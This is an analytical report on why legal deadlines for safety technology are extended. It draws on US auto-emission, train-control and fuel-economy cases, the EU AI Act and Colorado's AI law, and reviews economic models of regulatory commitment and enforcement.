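# Why legal deadlines for safety technology slip, and what AI rules can learn from them

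## How a safety deadline is set, enforced and moved

Many laws that require a safety technology set a date by which firms must have it. The United States gave carmakers until the 1975 model year to clean up exhaust gases, and gave railways until the end of 2015 to install equipment that can stop a train before it crashes. The European Union gave developers of certain AI systems until August 2026 to meet a list of safety duties. None of these dates held, and explanations differ. Firms point to the technology, critics point to the firms' lobbyists, and economists point to threats that nobody believed. Lawmakers have sometimes pointed to work that governments had not finished.

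In this report, the compliance date is the day a legal duty starts to bind the firms it covers. An extension is a later compliance date that lawmakers or officials grant to everyone or only to firms that meet stated conditions.

### From statute to inspection

On 31 December 1970, the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut exhaust emissions of hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide by at least 90 per cent from the levels permitted for 1970 models, beginning with 1975 models. The statute gave no limits in grams and no test. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal pollution regulator, set both in June 1971, limiting emissions to 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. This history comes from *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), in which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on the carmakers' request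 for more time.

Until 1970, federal officials could set limits on car emissions only at levels that existing technology could reach. Progress was slow, and the secretary in charge testified in 1967 that the state of the art tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". The 1970 law was technology-forcing, meaning that it demanded performance existing products could not yet deliver. In *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, the historian Johnson (2016) explains that such a law sets the required result and lets firms choose the device. Carmakers came to favour the catalytic converter, which depended on the oil industry because lead in petrol fouls the catalyst. The lead had to be removed, and Johnson describes a negotiation among government, oil companies and carmakers that satisfied none of them.

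Railways faced a different kind of dependence, on one another's equipment. Positive train control (PTC) stops or slows a train to prevent certain collisions and derailments. Trains of one American railway often run on another's track, so the two companies' equipment has to communicate. One large freight railway had to work out which of the 260 railways using its track needed the equipment, according to *Positive Train Control*, a September 2015 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress.

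In European product law, standards bodies often supply the technical detail. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties short of a ban on high-risk AI systems, which are those used for purposes the Act lists as sensitive, such as recruitment, or as a safety part of a regulated product. The Act states those duties in general terms, and European technical standards, called harmonised standards, turn them into requirements an engineer can test. Once a harmonised standard is officially cited, firms that follow it are presumed to comply. Member states must also appoint supervisors, and some systems need an outside assessment before sale.

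Firms have to spend money long before a deadline. According to the D.C. Circuit, Congress recognised that a carmaker needs about two years before production starts to prepare its tools and manufacturing processes, so the expensive decisions about 1975 models fell around 1972. Engineers could keep improving the design during those two years, but a company that waited until the last year to find out whether the government was serious would already have made those decisions.

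The last step is enforcement, in which officials inspect and, if necessary, punish, usually through several separate decisions. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office must take three steps to fine a firm over a system it supervises. It must send the firm its preliminary findings, then adopt a decision that the firm has broken the rules, and only then may it add a fine. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as introduced, required the attorney general to give a firm 60 days to fix a violation, where a fix was possible, before taking action. An automatic penalty removes these points where enforcement can stop, because the legislature sets the charge in advance and it falls due without a new decision by an official.

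Inspectors also need something to count, such as miles of track for PTC or, for a vehicle recall, the recall completion rate, which is the share of recalled vehicles that have been repaired or otherwise remedied. Enforcement is credible when firms expect it to happen if they miss the date. A heavy fine in the law adds little credibility if firms expect officials to stop partway through enforcing it.

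### Six ways a date slips

The simplest way to move a deadline is to pass a new statute. Congress passed one in October 2015 to move the positive train control (PTC) deadline from the end of that year to the end of 2018, and the EU adopted one in July 2026 for high-risk AI. Such a statute can give every firm more time without a finding that any particular firm needed it.

An agency can also suspend a standard, or lift it temporarily, on its own if the law gives it that power. The 1970 exhaust law contained what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch", which let EPA suspend the 1975 limits for a single year if four conditions were met. The suspension had to be essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare. The applicant had to have made all good-faith efforts to comply, and had to establish that effective technology was unavailable or had arrived too late. The fourth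 condition was that neither a National Academy of Sciences study ordered by Congress nor any other information before the agency indicated otherwise. EPA had 60 days to answer each application. It refused a suspension in 1972, then granted one in 1973 and set an interim standard, a weaker requirement that applies during the postponement.

A regulator can also extend a deadline firm by firm. The 2015 PTC statute required the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the rail-safety regulator, to give up to two years beyond 2018 to any railway that met six conditions. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Statement on Positive Train Control Implementation* lists them. By the end of 2018 the railway had to have installed all its hardware and acquired its radio spectrum. It had to have trained the staff wherever the system was running or under test. The largest freight railways and the passenger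 company Amtrak had to have the system in advanced testing or in use on most of their territory; smaller railways could generally qualify with one stretch in advanced testing. The last two conditions were a new schedule and a written promise to meet it. The first four conditions are examples of milestones, checkable steps that a firm must complete before the final compliance date. Four of the 41 railways reported that they had finished by the end of 2018. Most of those seeking an extension said they needed the full two years.

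Under non-enforcement, the date stays in the law but a firm that misses it faces no consequences. Officials may choose not to enforce the deadline or lack the staff to do so, and sometimes a court blocks enforcement. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's AI law on 27 April 2026, about two months before the law was due to apply.

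Delays caused by late government rules are harder to see, because the official deadline may not change. If an agency publishes its detailed rules a year late, firms lose a year of preparation, and pressure for an extension builds. Colorado's replacement bill, as introduced, allowed this to happen. Its duties began on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general had until the same day to issue rules on the explanation firms owe people after an unfavourable automated decision.

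The sixth way is to replace the duty before it applies. Colorado's 2024 AI law was first due to take effect in February 2026, and legislators moved that date to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027, according to Lowenstein Sandler's law firm memo *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Counting the months of delay understates this change because the duty also shrank. Replacement can also be partial. When Congress gave carmakers more time in 1977, it kept the original nitrogen oxide goal of 0.4 grams per mile only as a research objective, according to the policy magazine *Resources*.

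Most of the main cases combine several of these routes.

| Case | Original date | Final date | Who moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car emissions (hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide) | 1975 models | 1980 models for hydrocarbons; 1981 models for carbon monoxide, with waivers possible | EPA, by suspension; Congress, by statute |
| US airbags and other automatic crash protection | 1973 | 1990 models for automatic belts or airbags; 1998 models for airbags in all cars | Mainly the road-safety regulator and successive transportation secretaries |
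| Positive train control | 31 December 2015 | 31 December 2018; for most railways, up to 31 December 2020 | Congress, then FRA railway by railway |
| EU high-risk AI rules | 2 August 2026 for listed uses; 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 | European Parliament and Council |
| Colorado's AI law | February 2026 | 1 January 2027, for a narrower law | State legislature, twice |

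### What a moved date costs the firms that were ready

When a deadline is extended, a firm that met the original date has already paid for engineers, tools and testing, while a late rival has kept that money and has a financial advantage until the new date. Congress tried to remove this advantage for polluters in 1977 by basing penalties for non-compliance on the cost of compliance. Resources explained that the aim was to stop firms from profiting or gaining an advantage over competitors by delaying their pollution equipment. But a firm owes no penalty during an extension, so it keeps the advantage that the penalty was meant to remove.

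Suppliers are at risk too, because a company that builds a factory to meet a deadline may have no customers if the deadline moves. When the duty itself changes, some of the preparation is wasted. The 2024 Colorado law would have required risk-management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews, and the new law drops many of the old one's requirements. *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*, by the law firm Proskauer, told employers who had been preparing for 30 June 2026 to shift their planning to the new law.

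In the EU, a type of high-risk AI system that is lawfully on the market before the high-risk rules apply may stay on sale without additional obligations, as long as its design does not change significantly. Postponing the rules therefore allows more designs to qualify for this exemption. A developer that redesigned its product to meet the 2026 deadline may compete for years with one that launched in 2027 without having to make those changes.

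This helps explain why firms do not always want looser rules. After one extension, a sensible board will doubt that the next deadline will hold. In the 1970s, Johnson writes, even companies that would be affected demanded that regulators settle the rules, since uncertainty could be a greater threat than regulation.

### Four explanations

Industry usually explains a missed deadline by saying the technology was not ready. A feasibility claim is a firm's or industry's statement that it cannot comply by the date. Carmakers pressed this claim in 1972, arguing that EPA could count as "available" only technology that existed when they applied for the suspension. The D.C. Circuit rejected that reading but required the agency's forecasts to be reasonable. In 2015, railways told GAO that a major component of the system the largest railways had chosen was still late, and that small railways had trouble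 finding suppliers. If this explanation is right, the technology should also fail independent tests, spending records should show an early and serious effort, and even firms with strong reasons to finish should miss the date. A comparable rival that complies on time is evidence against the explanation.

Critics reply that industries often could comply but would rather not pay. The most serious accusation is collusion. In 1969 the US Department of Justice sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls. Ordinary political pressure is more common. Freight and passenger railways warned Congress in 2015 that they would probably have to halt traffic on major corridors without an extension, according to Metro Magazine's *GAO rail operators years behind schedule implementing PTC*. In Colorado, technology companies argued that the 2024 law would lead firms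 to avoid the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Such pressure does not show that the industries' claims are false. Internal documents that contradict a public feasibility claim would be much stronger evidence, as would extensions that follow political contact more closely than engineering progress.

Economists use the term time inconsistency for a government's incentive to abandon a threat when the time comes to carry it out. Before the deadline, the threat is useful because it makes firms invest. Once the deadline has passed, carrying it out may mean idle trains or closed car plants, and in 1973 about 28 per cent of American workers outside farming earned their living from the car industry and its products. Firms can foresee the government's retreat and hold back their spending. In autumn 2018, about three months before the PTC deadline, GAO still found it unclear how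 FRA would enforce the law against railways that missed it.

If this explanation is right, the same firms should work faster once they believe the threat. PTC provides some evidence that they do. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2020) notes that Congress gave FRA no power to extend the deadline beyond 2020. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was in operation on all 57,536 required route miles. But this long engineering project may simply have been nearing its end, and the railways also had about $3.4 billion in federal grants and loans.

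The remaining explanation is unfinished government work, which lawmakers themselves state most clearly. In the reasons attached to the 2026 regulation, the European Union said that standards, guidance and the establishment of national authorities were late, and that this threatened to raise costs so far that the original date was no longer justified. If that is the cause, duties that need no such groundwork should start promptly. One did, because the same law banned AI systems that generate nude images of real people, with effect from December 2026. This is weak evidence, since the ban was also politically easy. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, also presented the package as a step towards a more competitive Europe in its announcement of the law, *Artificial Intelligence*. That is a motive for delay unrelated to late standards.

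An extension is compatible with all four explanations. It shows only that, as the date approached, the people who could move it preferred waiting to enforcing it. The railways' warning about closed corridors could have come from companies that could not comply or from companies that wanted to frighten Congress, and either way it works only if Congress will not accept the closures. GAO's audit that September found real supplier problems, along with federal oversight too limited to track individual railways. The industry's trade association took the audit as confirmation that Congress needed to extend the date, according to Progressive Railroading's *GAO report underscores need for PTC extension, AAR's Hamberger says* (2015).

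The causes of delay also reinforce one another. A firm that expects an extension puts off spending on compliance, so by the deadline its claim that it cannot comply is true, and granting the extension is reasonable. The useful evidence therefore mostly dates from years earlier, when the firm was deciding how much to spend.

Even good test data can leave it unclear whether a technology is available. In 1972, EPA had results from 500 test vehicles. Only one had met the 1975 limits, and none had run the 50,000 miles for which cars had to keep meeting them. EPA adjusted the figures and concluded that the carmakers had not shown that the technology was unavailable. The National Academy of Sciences judged that the technology was not yet available, but thought that the larger manufacturers might succeed if drivers could replace the catalyst and buy low-lead fuel, among other conditions. Vehicle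 manufacturers had run 384 of the 500 cars, so most of the evidence about what they could achieve depended on how hard they had tried.

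## Models of why a government gives way

Time inconsistency is worst when complying late costs far more than complying early. A firm that puts off research and new tooling has only expensive options left at the deadline, such as withdrawing its most popular models. The government would then rather relax the rule, and a firm that foresees this never starts the work.

Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, observes that this argument is incomplete. It implies that no such rule would ever work, yet American carmakers installed pollution controls in the 1970s, after loud complaints and some delay. Kleit, then an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, built a model to explain why firms sometimes take the threat seriously.

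### Early costs, late costs and belief

In the model, a firm can improve its product early, by an amount F, or late, by an amount H. Early improvement costs aF² and late improvement costs bH², where b is generally larger than a. Because the amounts are squared, each extra unit costs more than the one before. Society values each unit at v. The best plan uses each method until one more unit would cost v, which gives F* = v/2a of early work and H* = v/2b of late work. Kleit assumes the legislature sets the standard at the sum of the two, S*.

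After the firm has done its early work, F, the government decides whether to keep the standard S*. If it grants relief, it still requires H* of late work, because that much is worth its cost whatever the firm did earlier. The relaxed standard is therefore F + H*. Each unit of early work raises this standard by one unit and does not reduce the cost of the late work, so a firm that is certain of relief does no early work.

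Now let p be the firm's belief that relief will come, as a probability. The firm chooses F to minimise its expected cost:

aF² + p·bH*² + (1 − p)·b(S* − F)²

One more unit of early work costs 2aF. It saves 2b(S* − F) of late cost, but only if the government enforces, which has probability 1 − p. Setting the cost equal to the expected saving gives F = (1 − p)bS*/(a + (1 − p)b). Since S* equals F*(a + b)/b, the firm makes this share of the optimal early investment:

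k = (1 − p)(a + b) / (a + (1 − p)b)

If a = 1 and b = 3, a given amount of work costs three times as much late as early. With v = 6, chosen to keep the numbers round, the optimum is 3 units early and 1 unit late.

| Belief in relief (p) | Share of optimal early investment (k) | Late bill if the government enforces | Society's gain from relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
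| 0.9 | 0.31 | 28.4 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 48 | 27 |

An even chance of relief reduces early investment by only a fifth, because the firm still invests to avoid an expensive scramble if relief doesn't come. Near-certain relief reduces it far more. The last column equals b(F* − F)², so it grows with the square of the shortfall. The government therefore has little reason to relent when a firm falls slightly short, but a very strong one when the firm has done nothing.

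### What one act of relief costs

Kleit models two rounds because a government that grants relief will have to regulate again. The firm does not know whether the president is strong enough to overrule the agency that runs the programme. A strong president grants relief when it serves the country. If the president is too weak or too busy to intervene, the agency enforces even when relief would serve the country. A firm that receives relief in the first round learns that the president can overrule the agency, so p rises to 1 and the firm does no early work in the second round.

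In the example above, that loss to society is up to 9 units, and a strong president weighs it against the immediate gain from relief. If the president values the next round almost as highly as this one, relief is certain only when the firm has done less than about 43 per cent of the optimal early work. A firm that intends to miss the standard is therefore better off missing it by a wide margin, and in Kleit's solution the firm either invests in full or invests so little that a strong president is sure to give way. With b = 3, it invests in full only if it thinks the chance of a strong president is at most about 44 per cent.

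That threshold falls to about 16 per cent if the president gives the next round only a fifth of the weight of this one, as a president facing an election might. Making late compliance more painful does not help either. As b rises from 1 to 6, the threshold drops from about 55 to 43 per cent, because the extra pain weakens the government's resolve more than it worries the firm. That pain comes from real losses, such as cars that nobody builds. A fine only moves money from the firm to the treasury, so it can hurt the firm without making enforcement equally harmful to everyone else.

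In Kleit's model, then, the rule survives only because the firm doubts that the president can control the agency. The agency always prefers to enforce, since its budget depends on a congressional committee whose members fought for the rule. Kleit concludes that a government may need to be less "reasonable" if it wants firms to believe it. In the published version, *Enforcing Time-Inconsistent Regulation* (Kleit, 1992), administrative procedures commit the agency to its mission. Congress did something similar when it gave the Federal Railroad Administration no power to extend the train-control deadline beyond 2020, although Congress could still have moved the date itself.

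The assumption of a stubborn agency is also the weakest one. Many committees include members with car plants in their districts, and an agency that answered to such a committee might welcome a reason to relent. Firms would then have little doubt that the agency would give way, and k would fall.

### Fuel economy in the mid-1980s

The model shows that a rule can fail even when the firm and the government both act sensibly and nobody lies about the technology. It cannot show how often this happens. Finding that out requires real cases, and Kleit's example is the American fuel-economy standard.

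In 1975 Congress set fuel-economy targets that rose to an average of 27.5 miles per gallon for each carmaker's new cars from the 1985 model year. The transportation department could lower the figure to the maximum feasible level, and it delegated that power to its road-safety agency. Carmakers petitioned for relief in 1984 and 1985. According to Kleit, the government granted it only when the model years were starting, which was too late for new designs, so the firms could have complied only by restricting what they sold.

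*Public Citizen v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1988), the D.C. Circuit's opinion as printed by Environmental Law Reporter, records the agency's reasoning. On 30 September 1985 the agency cut the standard for 1986 models to 26.0 miles per gallon, the most it thought General Motors and Ford could achieve. It warned that keeping the standard at 27.5 could lead to the loss of hundreds of thousands of sales and tens of thousands of jobs, while saving at most 210 million gallons of petrol a year, or 0.3 per cent of national use. The court upheld the cut. The agency's decision closely matches the end of the time-inconsistency story, because the remaining ways to comply were expensive and the government judged that they were not worth it.

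It is less clear whether the beginning of the story fits. The agency said that relief would be inappropriate if the firms had simply declined to take the necessary steps. It found that both firms had made adequate plans, and that falling petrol prices had then sent buyers back to larger cars. If that is right, the main cause was an unforeseen change in the market, and the firms' beliefs about enforcement had little to do with it. But an agency that wants to give way has a strong incentive to find that the firms tried, so its finding is not conclusive. The shortfall was about 5 per cent, which does not look like a large, deliberate miss. The size of the shortfall is an imperfect test, however, because the shortfall in Kleit's model is in early investment, and a fleet's average mileage also depends on what customers buy.

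The statutory penalty was $5 a car for each tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard, so a fleet averaging 26.0 would have owed $75 a car. The forecast of lost jobs therefore depends on the companies withdrawing large cars rather than paying.

NHTSA did keep granting relief. The standard stayed at 26.0 for 1987 and 1988, and NHTSA's *Passenger Automobile Average Fuel Economy Standards, Model Year 1989* (1989) records 26.5 for the following year. The Christian Science Monitor's editorial *Backsliding on auto mileage* complained that this was the fourth retreat in a row and noted that Chrysler expected to beat 27.5. This is evidence that 27.5 was technically achievable, but it does not show that General Motors could have met it at a similar cost, since Chrysler had dropped many of its large cars in the early 1980s, as Puller (2006) points out in *The strategic use of innovation to influence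 regulatory standards*.

The agency did not always give way. In 1987 General Motors and Mercedes-Benz asked it to lower standards for model years that had already ended, and it refused. Chief Judge Wald, writing for the D.C. Circuit, reported the agency's view that retroactive changes were inconsistent with the law. The refusal also fits Kleit's logic, because the companies had already built and sold those cars, so relief would have saved them money without saving any jobs.

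The decision on 1990 cars is harder to reconcile with Kleit's model. The agency kept the standard at 27.5 miles per gallon, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Competitive Enter. Inst. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Admin* (1992), although a court later held that it had not dealt adequately with the safety objections. In the model, a government that has relented once will do so again whenever it benefits from granting relief. In practice, governments change their minds, their staff and their estimates of the cost, so a firm that counts on relief because it was granted before is taking a risk.

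### When officials do not know what is possible

In Kleit's model, the government knows what compliance costs the firm. Real officials often depend on the industry to tell them, and *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) studies that problem. In Puller's summary, Yao shows that an industry choosing its investment jointly has an incentive to invest too little when the regulator cannot commit to a standard in advance and has incomplete information about how much the industry could invent.

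Economists call the underlying problem a ratchet. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* (Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné, 1995) compares it to the situation of prisoners of war, who can expect a heavier workload if they work hard at first and reveal how much they can do. Likewise, a carmaker that quickly builds a clean engine shows officials that they can ask for more, whereas disappointing results make a weaker standard look sensible.

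The government's ignorance and the companies' joint decision both matter. Officials who already knew what the industry could do would learn nothing from a poor result. A tax on pollution is one way to find out. *The informational value of environmental taxes* (Ambec and Coria, 2021) explains that a firm may cut emissions below the legal limit to save tax, which reveals its costs. If companies decide separately, one company's success can expose the others' excuses. A conspiracy like the one the Justice Department alleged against carmakers in 1969 would prevent that.

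Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné ask what a government can do when it cannot bind itself. Tying the date to the industry's readiness rewards foot-dragging, while a date fixed in advance may have to be revised if the industry isn't ready. They propose a threat with an uncertain date. In each period the government may impose the strict standard, which would force an unprepared firm to license foreign technology. The firm can avoid this by developing its own technology in two stages. If the project is too expensive for the firm to pursue without pressure, but not hopeless, the government does best to regulate with some probability, and to lower that probability as a reward once the firm completes the first stage. The firm then works on the project more often.

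This works because the government in their model would rather regulate an unprepared firm than leave things as they are. Kleit's government has the opposite preference when the firm has done nothing. The difference arises because the firm in their model can comply by buying the foreign technology. Without such a fallback, the threat is much harder to believe. The more the government values a home-grown success, the less often the firm develops its own technology, and the two economists describe governments that show this preference too openly as "taken hostage". In one encouraging example they give, Germany's environment minister Klaus Töpfer threatened to make carmakers take back scrapped cars. The companies hurried to set up disassembly systems, although his original 1993 deadline still slipped.

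### When a rival is ready

Puller drops the assumption that the industry acts as one. In his model, a regulator announces a standard, firms spend on research, the regulator looks at the results and resets the standard to whatever is best for society, and the firms then compete for customers. A firm whose research succeeds faces a tougher standard, which is the ratchet again. But its rivals face the same standard, and meeting it costs them more if they have done less research. Raising rivals' costs in this way can make the research worth paying for.

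Puller solves the model numerically, first for a monopolist. If the regulator can commit to the original standard, the firm does 0.12 units of research and society gets 98 per cent of the possible gain from regulation. If the regulator cannot commit, research falls to zero and the gain to 83 per cent. With two equal competitors, losing the power to commit has little effect, as research falls from 0.10 to 0.08 and the gain from 100 to 99 per cent. Neither firm can safely hold back, because the other might move ahead and lead the regulator to impose a tougher standard.

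A regulator who cannot commit may even get more innovation than one who can. This happens when one firm's basic compliance cost is roughly two to three times the other's. The firm with the lower cost then does extra research to provoke a standard that drives its competitor out of the market. If the gap is smaller, the regulator prefers to loosen the standard and protect competition, which removes that firm's reason to do the extra research. If the gap is very large, the regulator does not regulate.

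Puller finds signs of this behaviour in several industries. Whirlpool designed more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter rules. DuPont spent more than $400 million on replacements for ozone-damaging chemicals, supported international limits on them, and announced it would begin its own phase-out a year early. Some analysts thought it wanted to hurt smaller producers. The oil company Unocal showed California officials its research on cleaner petrol without mentioning its pending patents. The state then adopted a standard that overlapped with the patents, and courts let Unocal collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed. So this kind of rivalry can produce cleaner technology but also raise prices for customers.

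The effect depends on keeping the invention from competitors. In Puller's example, neither firm does any research if 80 per cent of one firm's technology leaks to the other. He also warns that a joint research venture can suppress innovation if all the industry's research goes through it. He does not claim that his numbers generalise, since they are sensitive to the equations he chose. The model is also harder to apply to deadlines, because his regulator can tighten a standard as well as loosen it. If a government only ever moves dates later, a company that finishes early cannot win a tougher rule and can only hope that the original date holds.

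Making regulation depend on readiness can nonetheless help. Carnegie Mellon University's *Considering How Many Firms Can Meet Pollutant Standards Can Spur Green Tech* (2020) describes a model in which a stricter standard becomes more likely as more firms are able to meet it. The study found that such a rule can motivate the development of new technology. An industry acting together, however, would have a reason to delay.

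### Choosing the date and the penalty together

A government can choose the deadline and the penalty together. Golmohammadi, Kraft and Monemian (2024), in *Setting the deadline and the penalty policy for a new environmental standard*, model this choice for two competing firms that both invest in development. They find that the government should set a date that just one firm will meet only if that firm is significantly better at development, production or both, so a slow competitor is not always a good reason for a later date.

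They also compare a charge for each period of non-compliance with a charge for each unit. If the penalty does not change how much the firms produce, the government either prefers the charge per unit or is indifferent. The fuel-economy fine was a charge per unit, since it grew with the number of cars. Neither charge removes the doubt about enforcement that holds back Kleit's firm.

A binding promise is not always best for society either. Theilen and Tomori (2023), in *Regulatory commitment versus non-commitment*, compare a regulator who sets a car emission standard before firms invest with one who sets it afterwards. Commitment leads to lower emissions and more electric cars. But when pollution damage is severe, social welfare is higher without commitment, partly because people buy more cars in total. Delay by an agency can also have benefits, so it is not proof of incompetence or industry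 control. According to *Towards an efficiency interpretation of regulatory implementation lags*, a longer wait before officials update a standard tends to encourage research by the regulated industry but discourage outside developers.

The models' results vary so much that almost any missed deadline will fit one of them. Puller explains that a proper test is difficult because it would need firms that face both fixed and adjustable rules, or regulators with different powers to commit. Historical records can at least help tell the mechanisms apart. If Kleit is right, early compliance budgets should be either close to full or very small, and they should grow when relief becomes less likely. Yao's mechanism requires companies to hold back together while officials lack independent information. If Puller's mechanism is at work, a company that is ahead should be lobbying to keep the rule.

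## Hearing and court records: US car emission standards, 1970 to 1981

The dispute over 1975 cars provides good evidence for telling these mechanisms apart, because carmakers testified in public, their suppliers sometimes contradicted them, and EPA subpoenaed company minutes. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) contains the agency's April 1973 ruling and the Senate hearings that followed.

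The date was ambitious from the start. *The Clean Air Amendments of 1970* (Greco, 1971) describes how slow procedures had held up the previous federal law. The health department was supposed to mark out ninety air-quality regions by the summer of 1970 but had marked out only forty by July, and by late September it had approved no state clean-up plans. For cars, Congress bypassed this process and put the 90 per cent cut in the statute. It also chose an earlier date than the industry had accepted. Senator Edmund Muskie, the Act's main sponsor, recalled that carmakers had agreed at the White House, more than a year before the Act, to reach clean-car goals by 1980.

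### A refusal based on a forecast

Volvo was the first to apply for a one-year suspension, on 13 March 1972. Ford, Chrysler, General Motors and International Harvester, which built light trucks and off-road vehicles, followed within weeks. On 12 May EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused all five applications because he could not find that they met the statutory conditions.

Since no car had run the required 50,000 miles, his staff had to forecast emissions at that distance. They multiplied a car's emissions at 4,000 miles, when a new engine is broken in, by a deterioration factor for later wear. The choice of factor could decide whether a car met the limit of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile. If a car emitted 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, the National Academy of Sciences' factor of 2.5 would put it at 0.75 grams after 50,000 miles, well over the limit. The factor of 0.80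 that EPA calculated for Ford's cars would put the same car at 0.24 grams, well under it. EPA never explained why emissions from Ford's cars would fall as the cars aged.

General Motors had done little testing of the most promising type of catalyst. EPA's staff therefore started with the emissions of a General Motors car without a catalyst and estimated how much a catalyst tested mainly on Fords would reduce them. The forecast that all three large companies could comply was based on one Ford, one Chrysler and this hypothetical General Motors car.

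The four American companies appealed, and in February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to EPA in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*. The companies had to prove that the technology was unavailable, because they held the test data. The court ruled that their tests of actual cars showed this was more likely than not, the ordinary civil standard of proof. EPA could still refuse a suspension if it forecast that the technology would be available, but it had to show that its forecasting method was reliable. The judges found that EPA had not shown this, because the method relied on too many unexplained assumptions.

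### Which mistake would cost more

The court set this burden of proof by comparing two mistakes. EPA might refuse a suspension and then find that the companies could not comply, or it might grant one they did not need. George Allen, an EPA official on the hearing panel, had argued that a wrong refusal was easier to correct. If nobody could meet the limits, the companies could apply again and the agency could relax them. But the agency could hardly withdraw an unnecessary suspension once companies had relied on it.

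The judges thought late relief would do serious damage. By then the companies would have tooled up, and the government would probably relax the limits to whatever the slowest of the big three could manage. The best-prepared company, which the judges believed was Ford, would suffer most, because its stronger emission controls would make its cars more expensive and worse to drive than its rivals' cars. The judges also feared lost production and lost jobs.

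The National Academy of Sciences expected a one-year suspension to have little effect on total emissions, because the limits for 1974 models were already far below what uncontrolled cars emitted. Stricter limits might even raise emissions for a while if buyers disliked the new models and kept their old cars. The court concluded that wrongly refusing a suspension was a greater risk than granting an unnecessary one, so EPA needed strong grounds to refuse.

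This reasoning assumes that the suspension would lose only one year. If companies took it as a sign that the 1976 date would move too, the loss would be greater, as in Kleit's two-round model. The judges answered that a limited "safety valve" would make it easier to be firm afterwards, and that the 1976 limits were an absolute judgment of Congress. Yet in the same opinion, which any carmaker could read, they wrote that officials would undoubtedly never use their legal power to shut the industry down, and recalled that Muskie himself had expected Congress to step in if a shutdown was in sight.

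### Catalysts in California first

The court gave Ruckelshaus 60 days to decide again but did not order a suspension. On 11 April 1973, he granted one with two sets of interim limits.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled cars | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limits for 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| National interim limits for 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
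| California interim limits for 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original limits for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Ruckelshaus thought the technology was probably good enough to pass the certification tests, but he saw a significant risk that he was wrong. Counting only results in which they had 95 per cent confidence, his staff forecast that cars making up at least 66 per cent of sales would pass. The figure was 93 per cent for General Motors, 55 for Ford, 26 each for American Motors and International Harvester, and zero for Chrysler. Two months earlier, the judges had worried about Ford as the company in the lead. Ruckelshaus expected the true shares to be higher, but after the court's ruling he could not rely on that.

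The decisive risk was in manufacturing. The industry would have had to make and fit about ten million catalysts in the first year, with almost no experience of mass-producing them. General Motors said it had shortened its usual machinery tests so much that serious production problems were very likely.

Ruckelshaus wrote that he might well have discounted such warnings if they had come only from carmakers, who had an obvious interest in sounding pessimistic. But Walker Manufacturing, which made the metal containers for catalysts, gave the same warning in the strongest terms, and the chemical company W. R. Grace agreed more mildly. Four other suppliers were more optimistic about their own plants, though none denied that the process as a whole might run into trouble. Ruckelshaus gave the suppliers' evidence weight because they would lose sales if the standards were delayed. His reasoning was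 sensible, but suppliers also depended on the goodwill of carmakers, so their warnings were not entirely against their own interest.

He could in effect require catalysts on every conventional car, require them on none, or phase them in. He chose to phase them in, starting in California, which had about a tenth of national car sales. That was enough to give every manufacturer practice without putting the whole industry at risk. Under a single, moderately strict national limit, companies with cleaner engines might have avoided catalysts altogether, while those that were behind might have needed them on most of their cars. The least advanced firms would then have gained most of the experience with catalysts.

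California also had the worst smog, its own inspectors and a long record of adopting controls before the rest of the country. Ford and General Motors had already offered to fit catalysts to all their models there. The state had asked for a carbon monoxide limit of 17 grams, but carmakers might have met that without catalysts, so Ruckelshaus imposed a stricter federal limit of 9.0 grams.

### What the companies said and did

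In the 1960s, carmakers had dropped a similar claim about feasibility within months. Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, recounts that a 1963 California law allowed the state to require exhaust controls within a year of certifying that practical, affordable devices existed. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not install any before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalysts from teams of outside suppliers. In August the carmakers announced that they could have their own devices ready for 1966. Because the state could require controls once anyone had a working device, holding back would only have lost the carmakers business to the outside suppliers.

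In 1972 a supplier again challenged the carmakers. Engelhard, which made catalysts, said that its device had met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles and that it saw no reason the device would not last 50,000. Ford objected that Engelhard had used lead-free petrol and a special oil, neither of which drivers would be able to buy in 1975. Both companies had money at stake, but evidence could settle their disagreement. EPA removed the fuel problem by requiring that suitable petrol be generally available by July 1974. It had issued the emission limits by mid-1971, so unfinished government work explains little of this first delay, although the agency's weak forecast did help the carmakers win in court.

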